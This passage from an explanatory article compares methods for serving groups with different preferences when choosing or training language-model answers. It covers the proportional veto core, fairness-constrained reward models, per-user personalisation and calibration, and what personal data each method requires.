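Suppose the base model writes answers like X 20 per cent of the time, like Y 50 per cent and like Z 30 per cent. With ε = 0, the 30 per cent minority can block X because it prefers the other 80 per cent of answers, which is more than the 70 per cent required. The majority can block Z because it prefers 70 per cent of answers to Z and needs only 30 per cent. No group can block Y, so Y is the only answer in the core. Unlike max-min, this rule uses no scores and gives smaller groups less power to block answers.

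But if the base model wrote answers like X 40 per cent of the time, the minority could no longer block X, and the majority could block Y. The rule also doesn't help when no compromise exists. In the original example, the base model writes blunt and tactful answers equally often, so the majority can block the tactful ones but the minority can't block the blunt ones.

To find an answer in the core, Chooi and colleagues draw a set of candidates, then repeatedly pick a person at random and remove that person's least favourite until one candidate is left. With two candidates like X, five like Y and three like Z, the last candidate is like Y about 80 per cent of the time and like X in most other cases.

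The guarantee holds only if the candidate set is large. With ε = 0.1, 30 candidates are enough to include an acceptable answer 95 per cent of the time. But identifying one with the same certainty requires about 10,800 candidates and nearly as many removals, according to the formula in the paper. Chooi and colleagues prove that no method can do fundamentally better in the worst case, though typical cases may need far fewer candidates.

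The experiments used statements and preferences that ChatGPT generated for different personas. The removal method reliably found answers close to the core, while the Schulze method sometimes chose answers far from it. A language model that simply wrote a common-ground statement also did well, but it did much worse when it was poorly matched to the population. No people took part, so the experiments don't show whether people would feel better served.

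The dependence on what the model writes is sometimes desirable. If a model writes neutral statements 99 per cent of the time and insults a minority 1 per cent of the time, any group larger than 1 per cent can block the insult, whereas the Schulze method would select it if a slight majority preferred it. But rare answers can also be good. If a model writes traditional answers only 4 per cent of the time, any group larger than 4 per cent that likes them least can veto them. Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that voters would have to find the model's mix of answers broadly acceptable. Their experiments had the model answer from the perspective of randomly drawn people, which should make the mix more representative.

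### Fairness constraints in reward training

Developers can also train a single reward model with requirements about groups. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* adds a penalty to the usual loss and increases it while the model violates whichever of three constraints the developer has chosen. Demographic parity is the requirement, described earlier, that the answers each group chose get the same average probability. Equalised odds applies that requirement separately to the pairs the model ranks correctly and the pairs it ranks incorrectly. The third, which the paper calls counterfactual fairness, compares groups only among people who share some other trait, such as age.

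These constraints can't resolve a direct conflict between groups if the reward model's input doesn't identify who is asking. Suppose the majority chose answer A, the minority chose answer B, and the model gives A a probability p of beating B. The minority's choice then gets probability 1 − p. Perfect parity on such pairs requires p = 0.5, so the two answers get equal scores and the reward model can't be used to choose between them.

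The method can instead give the reward model information about groups, either from labels or inferred by a language model. But it is mostly meant to stop sensitive traits from affecting the result. In the paper's example, an educational chatbot may adapt its advice to a student's age but not to their gender. This is a good way to prevent discrimination, but it doesn't help a group that wants different answers. The group information may also describe someone mentioned in the prompt rather than the user or the annotator.

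The theoretical guarantee depends on the smallest group. One of its error terms is inversely proportional to the square root of that group's number of comparisons, so the term is ten times as large with 100 comparisons as with 10,000.

### Selecting for one user

If the system knows who is asking, it can give majority members X and minority members Z. Everyone then gets an answer worth 0.9 to them, which no single answer in the example can achieve. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) calls this kind of change a Pareto improvement, meaning that some people gain and nobody loses.

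Learning what each person likes is difficult. PRISM, a dataset of conversations with people from many countries, averages only 19.5 comparisons per user, according to *EXACT* (2026). In *EXACT*'s tests, reward models trained for individual users predicted those users' choices with 50 to 59 per cent accuracy, depending on the base model, when guessing would give 50. In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) trained a pooled reward model on PRISM that was 64 per cent accurate for users outside its training data. The two tests used different models and comparisons, but they suggest that a poorly trained personal model can be worse than a pooled one for the average user. Someone with unusual tastes could still be better off with the personal model, because the pooled one may be wrong about their choices more than half the time.

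Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, reduce the amount of data needed by sharing most of the model between users. Each user's reward is a weighted sum of the same few base functions:

$$r_i(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{i,k}\,\phi_k(x,y)$$

For a new user, the system learns only the weights $w_{i,k}$. Training repeats this step, adjusting the starting weights and the base functions so that a few comparisons are enough to adapt to someone. It also emphasizes users whose preferences are hard to learn, since the majority would otherwise dominate the average. Cai and colleagues report that the method consistently outperformed the alternatives they tested. The method can only represent preferences that the base functions can express, so it may be unable to learn a taste that was absent from the training data.

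Preferences also change. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *PEARL*, selected among the answers of 21 language models to PRISM's participants, who sometimes gave the same answer very different ratings, such as 85 and 40 out of 100. Their system learns from each user's reaction to the selected answer and chooses the candidate with the highest value of

$$\mu_k + \gamma\,\varepsilon_u\,\sigma_k$$

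where $\mu_k$ is the predicted rating, $\sigma_k$ is the uncertainty of the prediction, and $\varepsilon_u$ is the size of recent errors for that user. The constant γ controls how much the system experiments. When it has been wrong about someone, it tries less certain answers. After a surprising error, it also becomes less confident about similar answers, but not about everything it has learned.

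In tests with simulated changes in preference, this approach beat always choosing the highest predicted rating by 4 percentage points. Models that stopped learning scored 0.480, below the 0.537 for a random choice. An outdated profile can therefore be worse than none, although real preferences may change more slowly than the simulated ones. The selection model is small enough to run in milliseconds on an ordinary processor, so computing power is not a major obstacle.

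### Calibration doesn't change the winner

Some personal adjustments make no difference to best-of-n. People use rating scales differently, so Raj converts the pooled score into a predicted rating for each person:

$$s_{ji} = \alpha_j\,r(x_{ji}) + \beta_j$$

$\beta_j$ reflects how generous person j's ratings are in general, and $\alpha_j$ reflects how much those ratings change with the pooled score. On PRISM, using a separate conversion for each person reduced the error in predicted ratings by 8.58 per cent compared with using the same one for everyone.

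But if $\alpha_j$ is positive, a higher pooled score always means a higher predicted rating, so the candidates stay in the same order. In the example about the colleague, the answers scored 2.1, 1.9, 1.2 and −0.3. For someone with α = 10 and β = 60, the predicted ratings are 81, 79, 72 and 57. For a harsher rater with α = 5 and β = 30, they are 40.5, 39.5, 36 and 28.5. The first answer has the highest predicted rating for both people, so both are told to confront the colleague.

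Raj proves that calibration with positive slopes can't change which answer best-of-n selects. A negative slope would reverse the order, but only one of the 1,394 people in the study had one, and accuracy on pairs of answers was 68.34 per cent with or without personal calibration. Combining the calibrated scores doesn't help either. If everyone's scores rank the same answer first, the mean, max-min and any sensible voting rule will select it. To help a minority, a system has to learn that people in the minority rank the answers differently. Calibration is more useful for training methods that depend on the size of the scores.

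The study still helps show how much data personalisation needs. The adjusted predictions were worse than the common conversion with about three ratings per person, but better with five or more. To avoid overfitting, the method moves each person's estimate towards the population average, especially if they have given few ratings. This improved predictions for 71.9 per cent of people and worsened them for 28.1 per cent. Raj warns that underrepresented groups could get the worse predictions if their members tend to give fewer ratings.

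The same pull towards the average could change the winner in a system that learns what each person likes. Suppose we represent a taste for tact as +1 and a taste for bluntness as −1. With a 70 per cent blunt majority, the average is −0.4. If a new user's ratings point to +1 but the system gives them only a quarter of the weight, its estimate is

$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times (-0.4) = -0.05$$

and it still selects the blunt answer. Minority users would have to supply more data than majority users before they got the answers they prefer.

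### What each method needs to know about people

| Method | Information required |
|---|---|
| Max-min across criteria | A reward model for each criterion, but nothing about individual users |
| Max-min across groups | The group behind each training comparison, and a common scale for the groups' scores |
| Habermas Machine | A written opinion from every participant |
| Proportional veto core | The least favourite remaining answer of each randomly chosen person |
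| Fairness-constrained reward training | Group labels, supplied or inferred |
| Selection for one user | Repeated ratings or choices from that user, linked to their identity |

Much of this information is sensitive. A written opinion on a political question reveals more than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and a record of someone's choices could reveal their religion or state of health. Inferring a group from the prompt avoids asking for personal details, but the system may guess something the user chose not to disclose. *PRISP* (2026), presented as a privacy-safe method, adapts to a person using one to 50 of their own examples. This limits what a company has to store, but the company could still learn something private from those examples. The removal procedure for the proportional veto core needs less personal information because it requires no lasting profile and each choice can be anonymous.

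Group labels can also be poor guides to what people want. Raj tested six traits, including age, education and political orientation. Only gender was clearly related to how people used the rating scale, and it explained less than 2 per cent of the variation. That result concerns ratings, not which answers people prefer, but it agrees with the earlier evidence that demographics predict disagreement poorly. Developers who use labels must also decide which groups count. Under max-min, each added group with distinct preferences gets a potential veto that people without a recognised label lack. The proportional veto core avoids this choice because its guarantee covers any set of people who agree, whether or not they have a label.

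Selection for individual users needs no group labels, but Gârbacea lists other risks, including filter bubbles, manipulation, and systems that lock people into their existing values. Someone who always prefers to hear that they are right would keep hearing it. Gârbacea proposes to personalise only within safety limits that apply to everyone, so disagreements about what is harmful would still need a collective decision. A score based only on the user's preferences also ignores the preferences of other people the advice affects, such as the colleague in the first example.
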